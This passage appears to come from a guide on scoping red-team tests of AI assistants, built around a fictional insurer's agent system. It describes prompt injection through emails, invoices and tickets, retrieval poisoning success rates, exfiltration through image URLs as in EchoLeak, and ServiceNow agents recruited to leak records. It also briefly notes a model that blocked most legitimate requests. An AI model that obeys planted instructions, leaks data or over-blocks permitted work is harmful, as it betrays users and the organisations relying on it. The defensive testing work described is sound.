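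An MCP server is also ordinary software that an attacker may reach directly. OWASP AI Exchange mentions database injection and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests to internal machines. Testers who only type into the chat window could miss both. A proposal should include conventional testing of the servers behind the tools, and buyers should be wary of vendors who look only at what the model writes. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that OWASP's buying guide treats this as a warning sign and lists the rate of unsafe tool calls among the measures a vendor should report for advanced systems.

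### What additional agents add

Suppose version C's three specialist agents handle correspondence, claims and customer accounts. With the orchestrator, that makes four components. If each could send messages to the other three, there would be 4 × 3 = 12 directed links. In version C the specialists communicate only with the orchestrator, so there are only 6 links, three from the orchestrator and three back to it.

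A system of n components has n(n - 1) one-way links when every component exchanges messages with every other, and 2(n - 1) when all messages pass through one central component. The difference grows quickly with n. Ten components have 90 links in the first design and 18 in the second.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers try altering messages and forging the sender's identity on each link. For version C, a tester might send the orchestrator a forged message from the claims agent stating that a supervisor has approved a payment. The tester should first confirm that the orchestrator handles a genuine approval correctly, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

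The count of 6 understates how far an attack can travel. The correspondence agent can't write to the accounts agent, but it can write to the orchestrator, which can pass the text on. There are six such indirect routes among the three specialists. If the orchestrator forwards free text, an instruction hidden in an email may reach the agent that changes bank accounts in two steps. If it forwards only a claim number and an amount, it drops most of the attacker's text. Spending an hour finding out what the orchestrator passes on could save days of testing individual routes.

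Shared memory can cancel the advantage of the central design. If all four components read and write the same store, each can influence the other three without sending a message, and there are again 12 writer-reader pairs. The scope should list the store as a separate component and state who can write to it.

Permissions multiply in a similar way. If each of version C's ten tools belongs to one specialist with its own credentials, there are ten combinations of agent and tool. If all three specialists share a login that opens every tool, there are 30, and an attacker who controls the correspondence agent can change a bank account without involving the others. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that a draft paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre proposes giving agents their own identities instead of shared credentials. An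 insurer that does this before the test may reduce the amount of testing needed and make the system safer.

Agents may also lend each other permissions for a single task. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes security guidance, describes tests for this in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). In one, the tester raises an agent's role, has it attempt a restricted action, lowers the role again and checks whether any of the extra access remains. In another, the tester moves an agent through several roles to see whether permissions accumulate.

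PyRIT, the tool in the title, is Microsoft's open-source program for automated attacks on AI models. CSA found it useful for long adversarial conversations, but it does not run agents, call tools or enforce permissions by itself. A test that uses only PyRIT simulates any roles and memory in the prompts. The result shows how a model responds when told that its role has changed, but not whether the insurer's account system would have accepted the request. A buyer who sees "multi-agent testing" in a proposal should ask whether the test will make the real agents call real tools in the copy of the system.

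State that persists between sessions makes each attempt more expensive. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that affects later decisions, possibly for other users. To test this on version C, the tester has to plant the text in one session, open a second session to see whether it works, and then clear the memory. The 149 attempts from the earlier example would take 298 sessions. If the tester doesn't clear the memory each time, the attempts are no longer independent.

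Work that passes through several agents can also stop halfway. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to provoke tool errors, partly completed tasks and unexpected choices by the orchestrator. If version C changes a postal address but fails before sending a notice to the old address, the customer won't learn of the change. An attacker who can cause that failure could use it to hide the theft.

### Why the number of agents can mislead

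All of this makes a system with several agents more work to test than the same system with one. That doesn't mean a buyer can rank different systems by counting their agents. OWASP AI Exchange divides a penetration test of an agent system into four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure, and communication between agents. A system with one agent lacks only the last layer, and it can still have every tool in version C.

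One agent that can pay insurance claims can do more harm than five that only read public help pages. If the five all exchange messages, they have 20 one-way links between them, while the paying agent has none. A tester could spend a week on those links and only get an assistant to give a wrong answer about burst pipes, whereas one successful attack on the paying agent sends money to a criminal.

Kroll's work for a retailer shows how much can depend on a single agent. Customers uploaded a photo of a receipt, and the software checked it against purchase records. It paid the refund if everything matched and sent doubtful cases to a person. Kroll's testers placed text over the image of an invoice, and the agent that validated it approved the refund immediately instead of sending it for review. The attack didn't require a chat window or any messages between agents.

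In another assessment, Kroll examined a telephone agent that identified callers by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. Kroll reports no successful takeover, but notes that the agent needed access to the transactions to ask its questions, so a successful prompt injection could have revealed the answers as well as triggered the reset. A buyer who described this system only as "one voice agent" would have left out its access to transactions and its ability to reset passwords, both of which the tester needed to know about.

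If the five reading agents can see claims, medical reports and bank details, each link between them is a way for confidential records to move towards someone who should not have them. The five may well need more testing than an agent that can only approve refunds of up to £20. The estimate should therefore start with what the agents can reach, then consider the links between them.

### How CSA, AWS and NIST grade such systems

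Buyers will find three published schemes in proposals and internal policies, but none gives a number of attempts. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) wrote its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) with OWASP AI Exchange. The guide groups tests into 12 threat categories, including goal manipulation, memory exploitation, collusion between agents and supply chain weaknesses, but it has no levels. CSA's 2026 work on PyRIT still builds on this edition.

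The categories work best as a checklist. Version A has no tools and no second agent, so its owner can strike out collusion, while the owner of version C must justify every category left out. The checklist can't be used to decide how deeply to test the remaining categories. The guide also calls for continuous testing, and Waters (2025) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* that it urges companies to make red teaming part of the development of such systems. This advice is more useful to an insurer for planning a year of testing than for deciding the size of one test.

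NIST separates systems with one agent from systems with several, but its guidance for both is still at the planning stage. It is preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to a particular technology or use (Pillitteri and Vassilev, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, 2025). NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the two kinds of system in almost identical terms, but adds that the agents in a multi-agent system work together and coordinate their actions.

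In October 2026 NIST renamed the project because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The only downloadable outline covers predictive AI, such as software that helps decide on loans. In it, NIST (2026) assumes a moderate-impact system. If NIST makes the same assumption for the agent overlays, they will not distinguish an agent that pays claims from one that reads help pages. They will also be lists of controls to implement, so a tester could use them to decide what to check but not how often.

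AWS, Amazon's cloud business, comes closest to offering a scale. Its matrix grades a system by agency (what it may do) and autonomy (how far it acts without a person). AWS explains the four levels, called scopes, with an assistant that arranges meetings. In Scope 1, the assistant finds free times and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2, the assistant books the meeting after the person approves. In Scope 3, a person asks for a meeting and the assistant books it without further approval. In Scope 4, the assistant learns from another agent that six people have agreed to meet on Friday and books a time without being asked.

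AWS places a system in Scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action. Version C is therefore in Scope 3, or in Scope 2 if staff approve every use of the four tools that change data. The approval has to come from someone other than the attacker, since a dishonest customer will confirm a fraudulent claim. Neither scope fits version C exactly, because AWS lists autonomous orchestration of several agents only under Scope 4.

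The matrix has two gaps when used to size a test. It places versions A and B in Scope 1 because neither can change anything, although version B reads internal documents for three groups of users and needs considerably more testing. It also gives a system with a single tool for changing addresses the same grade as version C, which has ten tools. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes a version with several dimensions, which might separate such cases better.

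AWS's boundary is more useful to an insurer when applied to each tool instead of the whole system. In version C, the six reading tools would then be in Scope 1 and the four others in Scope 3. If a claims handler had to approve every change of bank account, the tool that makes those changes would drop to Scope 2, and the testers could move some of their attempts from the model to the approval step. For the reading tools, the insurer would still have to consider separately how sensitive the records are, because the matrix gives a help page and a medical report the same grade.

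## Retrieval and other content from outside

The amount of testing a retrieval source needs depends mostly on who can read it and who can write to it, and counting the assistant's tools doesn't measure either. A help page and a medical report need different tests, even though the assistant only reads them, because anyone is allowed to see the help page and almost nobody is allowed to see the report. A customer's email differs from both because any outsider can write one.

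### From an email to an answer

Suppose a policyholder emails the insurer about a burst pipe and attaches a plumber's invoice. Version C first adds the message to its collection. A connector, a program with its own login to the mailbox, fetches the email, and a parser extracts the text from the message and attachment. The parser may keep text that no human reader would see. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes attacks that hide text in a document so that it survives parsing and later influences the answer. Parsers are also ordinary software, so a malformed file might crash one or make it send requests to the insurer's internal machines.

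Next, the software splits the text into chunks, often of a few hundred words. An instruction split across two chunks may stop working. But a long document produces many chunks, and each could match somebody's question.

A second, smaller model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program can sometimes recover the text from these numbers. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on defences for retrieval systems. In one of them, encrypting the embeddings cut the quality of the recovered text from 83 to 12 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with the original. In another, on clinical notes, recovery barely worked even without protection, because the attack program worked poorly on medical language. A tester who fails to recover the insurer's medical reports should therefore show that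 the same method works on some other text.

The index stores the embeddings, the chunks and usually each chunk's source, author and date. When someone deletes a document, the index may only mark its entry as deleted. Liu and colleagues cite work in which such entries stayed recoverable until the operator rebuilt the index.

When a claims handler asks about the burst pipe, the software embeds the question and returns the closest chunks, perhaps five or ten. It also has to leave out anything this handler isn't allowed to see. It then inserts the chunks into the prompt, often with labels for source and date. If an outsider can forge a label, for example by using "Claims Department" as the sender's name, the model may treat the text as more reliable than it is. The model then writes an answer and the web page displays it. Browsers load images automatically, so an image address in the answer can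 carry data to whoever runs the server at that address.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends tests for nearly all of these steps. They require much more than a login to the chat window.

| Step | What the tester needs | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The route outsiders use, such as the public email address | Whether hidden text and malformed files get through |
| Splitting | A list of the chunks from a test document | Whether the attack text stays in one piece |
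| Embedding | A copy of the stored embeddings, as a thief with a backup would have | Whether a program can recover the text |
| Storage | Permission to delete and restrict test documents | Whether the index and any cache follow the change |
| Search | Direct access to the search function, with several users' logins | Which chunks each user gets |
| Insertion into the prompt | The prompt template, or a log of finished prompts | Whether forged labels reach the model |
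| Output | The real web page and a server the tester controls | Whether displaying an answer sends anything to that server |

The testing firm Cobalt, which sells a separate test level for retrieval systems, asks clients for diagrams of the pipeline before it starts.

### Who can write and who can read

A request to "test the RAG" usually combines two questions: whether an attacker can put text where the model will read it, and whether users can retrieve documents they aren't allowed to see.

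A system can let outsiders plant text or show users documents they shouldn't see, and either problem can occur without the other. If only staff can write to version B's internal documents, a customer can't plant anything there, but a faulty permission check may still show him a fraud investigator's notes. On a public forum, everyone is allowed to read everything, but any member can plant text for the forum's assistant to find.

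To test for planted text, a tester needs write access to a source, ideally the same access an attacker would have. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending the text through the real pipeline and confirming that the search returns it before testing whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, a failed attack might only mean that the parser dropped the text.

To test what users can read, a tester needs accounts and a set of documents with known permissions, so that each search has a known correct result. The tester should query the search function directly, without the model. OWASP AI Exchange counts it as a failure if the search returns a forbidden chunk, even if the model then declines to use it. The refusal depends on the model, and a differently worded prompt may get the model to use the chunk.

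These failures often start with the account the search software uses. In an example SRLabs bases on its assessments, an assistant needs to read only the ticket its user has opened, but its service account can read every ticket and the internal wiki. A tester can find this by checking the account's permissions before sending any prompts.

Checking the answers for copied sentences is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues built a small test system with a filter that blocked copied wording. The filter stopped all copying of 20-token passages (roughly 15 words), but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

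An outsider's text can make an assistant act with someone else's permissions. A stranger's email can change a logged-in customer's account, or make a claims handler's assistant look up a medical report. If the scope covers only permissions, testers would record the lookup as correct behaviour.

### How often planted text works

Most research on planted text concerns corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to a collection to change the system's answers. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) traces it to work from 2023, in which a few planted passages appeared in the search results for many questions. A later attack, PoisonedRAG, targeted particular questions and succeeded 90% of the time on standard datasets, according to *Semantic Chameleon* (2026). *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports success rates of 85% to 97% for two newer attacks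 on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, against models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

Poisoning attacks succeed much less often when the collection holds more texts with the correct answer. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on a system that gave GPT-4o-mini the five texts closest to the question. One version of PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker knows the question but can't see the collection or use the search software, succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets. That rate fell to 11% after the researchers added more texts containing the correct answers, and to 3% after a larger addition. For the attack that held up best, the rate fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

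The test copy of the system should hold a realistic number of documents on each topic. If it holds only 20 invented emails, the search may return the testers' planted email for almost any question, and the test will then overstate the risk.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested an attacker who could add a single document of at most 100 words. The attacker knew the question and its correct answer but had no other access to the system. On GPT-5.5, the wrong answer appeared in 29% to 91% of responses, depending on the attack and the set of questions. The best attack on GPT-5.5 was not the best on GPT-5.2, so a tester who tries only one attack may get a misleadingly low rate. The measure can slightly overstate the attacker's success, since a response that mentioned the wrong answer only to reject it would also count.

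These rates are far above the 0.2% that Anthropic reported for a single prompt injection against Claude Opus 5. Both the models and the tasks differ. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in a document, whereas a retrieval system is useful only if the model relies on the facts in its documents. An email to version C might just state, falsely, that a supervisor approved a claim on 3 May. Testers should try false statements as well as instructions, particularly on insurance matters, where the model has no other information to check them against.

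All of this assumes that the attacker can predict the question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much of the question the attacker has to know. They added five documents per question to a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and checked whether at least one appeared in the top ten results. For longer questions, this happened 39.5% of the time when the planted documents contained two randomly chosen terms from the question, and 89.5% of the time when they contained four. When the documents contained the full question, the rate across the whole set of questions was 100%. A stranger who writes to an insurer about a burst pipe can guess several words of the handler's next question.

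Sung and colleagues measured only the search, not what a model did with the results. Other studies place the planted text straight into the retrieved set, a difference that *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) makes explicit. A buyer who compares rates needs to know which kind of study each came from, because the chance of a complete attack is a product:

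chance that the search returns the text × chance that the model acts on it once it has read it

If the search returns the email for 40% of questions and the model obeys it in 2% of those cases, the complete attack works 0.8% of the time. A tester would need 373 complete attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Measuring the two rates separately takes far fewer. The same search on an unchanged index usually returns the same chunks, so asking a few dozen different questions once each gives a rough estimate of how often the search returns the email. To measure how often the model obeys, the tester picks a question that returns the email and makes the usual 149 attempts. The tester should then run the complete attack a few times to confirm that the parts work together in a real conversation. Zhang and colleagues found attacks less effective in long conversations, which they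 attribute to software that rewrites each question before searching.

### What data theft requires

SRLabs says that prompt injection needs three things to cause damage: access to private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had already described the same three requirements in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* in June 2025. He listed more than a dozen products in which people had found such leaks. The vendors had usually fixed them by blocking the way to send data out, which suggests that this is often the easiest of the three to remove.

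usd AG approaches the same ground through the flow of data. Its testers ask which components accept outside input, where the system stores that input and where it enters a prompt. The answers show where untrusted content can meet private data, and the buyer can then ask what could carry the data away.

A path that lacks any one of the three can't leak private data to an outsider, so the parties can cut it from the scope or test it with only a few attempts. In version A, a planted instruction could send the attacker only public help pages. In version B, strangers can't get text to a claims handler's assistant if only staff write to the internal documents.

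But SRLabs states the condition too broadly for scoping. A stranger's email can do serious damage by triggering a change to a payout account, without any private data being read or sent out. This attack needs only untrusted content and a tool that can make changes. The condition is also little help against a dishonest customer, who can read stolen data on their own screen. It works best for identifying attacks in which an outsider steals data through another person's session.

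Ways for data to leave a system can be easy to overlook. Version C has no tool for sending email, but data could still leave through links and images in its answers, or through a change of postal address that sends later letters to the attacker. Testers should list these routes before anyone removes an attack path from the assessment because data supposedly has no way out.

### EchoLeak and the scopes that would have missed it

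Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats, met all three conditions in early 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sold AI security products, found the flaw. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot something and the search returned that email, the model followed the instructions in it and placed sensitive data in the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, sending the data with the request, without the employee clicking anything.

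The attack could reach anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, shared files or Teams messages. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. They describe changes that remove certain links and images from outside content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's work.

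Several ordinary-looking scopes would have missed this flaw:

- A scope that assumed only dishonest employees would have left out the attacker, who had no account and never opened Copilot.
- A test of the model alone would have had no mailbox to plant the email in.
- A test through a programming interface, without the real web page, would have had no browser to request the image.
- A retest of an earlier fix might have stopped too soon. *Trust No AI* (2024) records a similar leak in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, which needed the user to click a link.

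Whether testers detect an outgoing request also depends on where they look. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the request came from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a company's own browser and device logs might therefore show nothing. A tester who controls the receiving server would see the request whichever machine sent it.

Testers limited to the chat window could still paste in the text of a hostile email and see whether the model follows its instructions. The result might overstate the risk, because the model may follow a user's instructions more readily than a document's, or understate it, because an input filter that checks typed messages may not check retrieved text. The pasted text also skips the parser, the splitting, the search and the labels. These testers can't find out whether deleted claims remain in the index,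 and if the assistant refuses to show them a forbidden document, they can't tell whether the search had already returned it.

### Dividing the attempts in version C

Version C has three sources and ten tools, which make 30 combinations. A full test, at 149 attempts per combination, would take 4,470 attempts. But the attacker in scope is a stranger, who can add content only to customer emails. That leaves ten combinations, or 1,490 attempts.

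Six of those ten involve tools that only read data, and a stranger gains nothing from them unless the data can get out. The testers can therefore check that first, by putting links and images that point to their own server into answers and seeing whether the page removes them or refuses to load them. As with the login checks on tools, a few dozen requests should be enough. If the page blocks them reliably, the six reading tools can drop to a small number of attempts each, while the four tools that change data keep their full 149 attempts each, or 596 in total. The address change is one of those four, so the tests also cover data sent out by post.

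The email attempts should include instructions and false statements, in message text and in attachments. Some should be in emails that are a poor match for the handler's question, because OWASP AI Exchange warns that search software can return unexpected chunks of text.

The testers' main task with the help pages and internal documents is to check that outsiders can't write to them. They can try to edit a help page with a customer's login and ask the insurer where each internal document came from. If claims handlers save customers' invoices among the internal documents, for example, the plumber's invoice would move from a source the insurer distrusts to one it trusts. The testers would then need to make separate attack attempts through the internal documents. They would also need to do this if the insurer adds a dishonest employee to the list of attackers.

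If the budget doesn't stretch that far, OWASP AI Exchange would have the report list the untested source as a finding.

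## User roles and role-dependent behaviour

An AI assistant usually acts with the rights of the person using it, so a hostile instruction in a customer's email can do more damage if a supervisor's assistant reads it than if a claims handler's does. Roles also affect what a dishonest user can ask for directly. In both cases, how much testing is needed depends on what enforces the differences between roles.

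Ordinary code can enforce the differences between roles. For example, an insurer's account system can look up who has logged in and reject a customer's request for a fraud review, however it is worded. Alternatively, the developer can rely on the model, giving it an instruction such as "Discuss settlement ranges with claims handlers but not with customers" and a line of text naming the current user's role. The code gives the same result every time, while the model may follow the instruction hundreds of times and then fail to follow it.

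Some role instructions don't need a security test. If the assistant explains an excess in plain words to customers and in technical terms to claims handlers, a customer who gets the technical version learns nothing secret. But if every user's prompt contains settlement ranges, a customer only has to get the model to reveal them. The insurer could instead have its code build a separate prompt for each role and leave the ranges out of the customer's prompt. Testers could then read a few finished prompts instead of making hundreds of attempts to extract the ranges through the chat window.

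### The token reset, before and after the repair

A prompt can fail as a permission check even when it contains the right information. In Include Security's example, the application knew that Eve had logged in and put her name next to each of her messages, but it relied on the model alone to check permissions. The model refused when Eve asked for Bob's token, because the two names didn't match. But when she wrote that Bob had asked for the reset, the model treated Bob as the person asking and reset his token, even though Eve's name was still next to the message.

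The format in which models receive text makes this mistake easier. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual format separates the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers, but has no separate place for each of several users. Developers therefore write users' names into the same text as the users' messages, and the model has to work out which name came from the application and which came from Eve.

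In the repaired design, the server identifies Eve from the login credential in the request's authorization header, which the model can't access. She can still claim that Bob asked, but the request has no field the model could use to pass that claim on.

The repair also makes the test much smaller. A tester who got 149 refusals in a row from the original chatbot could conclude only that their attacks work less than about 2% of the time. To test the repaired version, the tester can send the server three crafted requests: one without a credential, one with an expired credential and one with an extra field naming Bob. The server should reject the first two and must not reset Bob's token in response to the third.

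Code only partly enforces a permission if the model supplies the user's identity, though a buyer may believe the enforcement is complete. Suppose the model fills in a field called "requested by", and the server checks whether that person may reset the token. If Eve persuades the model to enter Bob's name, the server will allow the reset because Bob may reset his own token. Testers should therefore find out where each check gets the user's identity. If it comes from the model, the permission needs as many test attempts as one that exists only in the prompt.

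### Nine pairings for each sensitive function

Testers can list the permission tests by pairing the role of the person who makes a request with the role of the person whose records or authority it targets. Versions B and C have three roles. A user in any role can target someone in either of the other two, which gives six pairings. A user can also target someone else in the same role, as when one customer asks for another's claim, which adds three more. That makes nine pairings for each sensitive function. With n roles there are n² pairings, so a fourth role would raise the number from 9 to 16.

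One possible policy for a tool that opens files looks like this:

| Person asking | Customer's file | Claims handler's file | Supervisor's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Refuse another customer's claim | Refuse case notes | Refuse fraud reviews |
| Claims handler | Open assigned claims, refuse others | Refuse a colleague's case notes | Refuse fraud reviews |
| Supervisor | Open | Open | Refuse another supervisor's fraud reviews |

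A user's role isn't always enough to determine what they may access. A claims handler, for example, may be allowed to open a customer's file only if assigned to the case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that what a support assistant may do should depend not only on role but also on the user, the customer relationship, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Testers who check only that claims handlers can open claims and customers can't would miss a handler opening a neighbour's file without being assigned the case.

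Such lists grow quickly. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports a similar count for agent roles instead of user roles, with an average of 4.6 roles per task. For each role, people sorted the available tools into required, forbidden and unnecessary, which produced about 55 entries per task, roughly half of them forbidden. These entries don't cover every case, because an agent also fails if it uses the right tool on the wrong customer's record.

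The buyer should send the tester a table of roles and permissions without waiting for a request. Cobalt's *Pentest Preparation Checklist* includes the number of roles in its list for web applications but not in its list for AI applications. Testers also need enough accounts to cover every pairing of roles. Version C's scope provides accounts for two customers, one claims handler and one supervisor, which cover seven of the nine pairings. The other two need a second claims handler and a second supervisor.

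### Cutting the number of role tests

If all ten of version C's tools count as sensitive, there are 90 pairings to test. At 149 attempts each, that is 13,410 attempts, far more than anyone is likely to pay for.

Most of the saving comes from finding out where code makes the decision. For those pairings, the tester sends one request the server should refuse and a similar one it should allow. The second request is needed because a broken tool would also appear to refuse the attack. If code enforces the permissions on eight of the ten tools, this takes at most 144 requests for 72 pairings, and a script can send them in minutes. The tester should still check each tool separately, even if they all use the same permission service, because a developer may have forgotten to call the service from one of them.

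The model controls access through the other two tools, which leaves 18 pairings to test. In the table above, supervisors may open customers' and claims handlers' files, so two of the nine pairings are allowed. If the same policy applies to both tools, 14 pairings remain, which need 2,086 attempts. If the only attacker with an account is a dishonest customer, only the customer row matters, and its 6 pairings across the two tools need 894 attempts. Adding dishonest employees to the scope would more than double the number of attempts.

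The tester can often stop earlier. If one sentence in the prompt guards both tools and an attack gets past it, the insurer already knows to move the check into code. Testing the remaining pairings would mostly confirm the same finding, and the money would be better spent on a retest after the repair.

### Attacks that need two accounts

The nine pairings cover requests that users make for themselves, but a user can also leave text for somebody else's assistant to act on. For example, a customer types an instruction into the damage description of a claim. When a supervisor later asks for a summary, the assistant reads the instruction while it has the supervisor's rights, and may open a fraud review or approve a payment. Security researchers call this second-order prompt injection. It works like the stranger's email, except that the attacker has an account and can log in later to collect the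 result.

In November 2025, the security software company AppOmni published an attack of this kind on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software for support tickets and other company records. Its researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, he put an instruction in a ticket. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instruction and recruited a second agent that could change records. The agents copied the contents of a ticket the user wasn't allowed to open into the user's own ticket. In other tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed company records to an outside address.

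Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of the person who started the conversation, not whoever wrote the text they read. Three default settings also let agents recruit each other: the available models supported it, the software put agents from the same channel on one team, and each agent was visible to the rest. The tested attack also depended on tools that ran without a person approving each step. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

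According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025). AppOmni (2025) announced a product for blocking such attacks on ServiceNow the same month, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. ServiceNow's reply still matters to buyers because, if the vendor considers the behaviour correct, each customer's settings determine whether the attack works. An assessor would learn little about the live system by testing a copy with different agent teams or approval settings.

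In AppOmni's main example of second-order prompt injection, the important difference was between two users, one who could only submit tickets and one who was an administrator. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which could lead testers to focus on the agents instead of the users. Comparing the agents' tools would show what the agents could do together, but not that an ordinary user could direct them.

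A test with one account can't find this weakness. With only the low-privileged account, the tester can plant the text, but no administrator's agent ever reads it. With only the administrator's account, the tester may see the agent follow the instruction planted in a ticket, but the agent only copies information between records the administrator can already read, so no user gains access to anything new. The violation appears only when the low-privileged user logs back in and finds the secret record.

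The scope should therefore give the testers both accounts, a record that only the more privileged account can open, and permission to use the privileged user's assistant. A unique phrase in that record makes a leak easy to recognise. Version C has three pairings from a less privileged user to a more privileged one: customer to claims handler, customer to supervisor, and claims handler to supervisor. Pairs within a role also matter if two claims handlers have different cases. Each attempt takes at least two sessions, so testers should start with the text fields that privileged users' assistants read every day. The buyer can ask prospective providers for an example of such a test. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's buying guide covers attacks in which a user-level agent calls administrator-level tools.

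### How well models follow permission rules

If an insurer leaves permissions to the model, a better model might make the repeated attempts unnecessary. Benchmarks give some support for this, but mainly when nobody is trying to deceive the model.

*OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) reported an early, discouraging result. It gave 16 models a user's permissions and a request, and had each model choose full, partial or no access. The benchmark covers 40 types of permission. Of its 70,000 items, 40,000 involve one permission, 10,000 involve three and 20,000 involve five. Models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model gives an answer wrongly and when it fails to give that answer where it should. With one permission, GPT-4.1 scored between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the type of answer. With five, it scored about 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better.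 Models often chose partial access when the rules clearly required full access or none.

The score of 0.27 is below the roughly 0.33 that random guessing would get if the three answers were equally common, so it may reflect faults in the questions or reference answers as well as in the models. Language models helped generate the data, and the explanations for about 750 of the hardest items needed substantial correction or replacement.

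*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) used a task with clearer answers. The researchers defined four roles for each of 233 databases, from full access down to a few harmless tables, and had models either write a database query for the user's question or refuse. On the simpler of two question sets, GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.80 for refusals. When it first wrote the query and then checked it against the policy in a separate step, the score rose to 0.88, but it still let through about 14% of the requests it should have refused. Training a small model on the permission rules raised its score to 0.93 on similar questions but only to 0.66 on the harder set. Long policies lowered the scores of every design tested.

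Klisura and colleagues produced the correct answers with an ordinary program that compared each query with the role's permissions. An insurer with equally clear rules could put such a program in front of its database and would not need the model to decide which queries to allow.

Newer models are considerably better at applying written rules. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that review an agent's action before it runs. The action stays the same while the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund may be allowed under an active delegation but forbidden once someone has withdrawn the delegation. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning switched on, judged all 160 test cases correctly. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software, it was right 99.1% of the time. It wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests,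 letting a user open a top-level folder because he owned a document inside it.

The gap between the two sets of scores shows that the 2025 result no longer describes what a good model can do with clear rules, though it doesn't measure progress directly because OrgAccess used different tasks. The choice of model still matters a great deal, since the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the same 448 forbidden requests.

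Tests of role-dependent behaviour also need to be repeated. In a separate comparison, Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same 80 forbidden requests in three runs, and it allowed 3, 0 and 14 of them. When they asked for a more detailed answer, the model failed to give a usable decision on about three quarters of all requests, and the system blocked all of those. A tester who counted only blocked attacks would have rated that version highly, although it also blocked most legitimate work. This is another reason to pair each forbidden request with an allowed one.

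None of these requests came from an attacker who, like Eve, rewords a request after a refusal. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on a benchmark that includes false claims of authority and has several people question one assistant that guards information such as salaries. Privacy violations increased as conversations went on, so testers should try to access other users' records late in a conversation as well as at the start.

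In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a simulated fraudster talked to a banking agent with 17 tools and access to 698 internal policy documents. Given the relevant documents, four agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 attacks safely, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best. When it had to find the documents itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. The results are preliminary because each attack ran once, an AI judge did all the grading, and the four agents didn't include the strongest models available. The runs also included no legitimate requests, so the scores don't show how often an agent would turn away an honest customer.

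Several of the attacks began with a failed attempt, followed by a request that would normally have been acceptable. For example, a caller might nearly guess a recovery code and then give the correct one. A permission check that uses only the latest request would accept the second code, so testers should include conversations in which the user has already failed an identity check or admitted something that rules the request out.

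## Guardrails

Guardrails can stop an attack that would otherwise work on the model, but they also give testers more to bypass. Version C of the insurer's assistant has an input filter, an output filter, and whatever refusals the developer trained into the model. The insurer could add other guardrails.

| Guardrail | Example for version C | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The developer trains the model to ignore instructions in documents | By probability |
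| System prompt | A sentence forbids changes that only an email asks for | By probability |
| Input filter | A second model scores each email for signs of prompt injection | Usually by probability |
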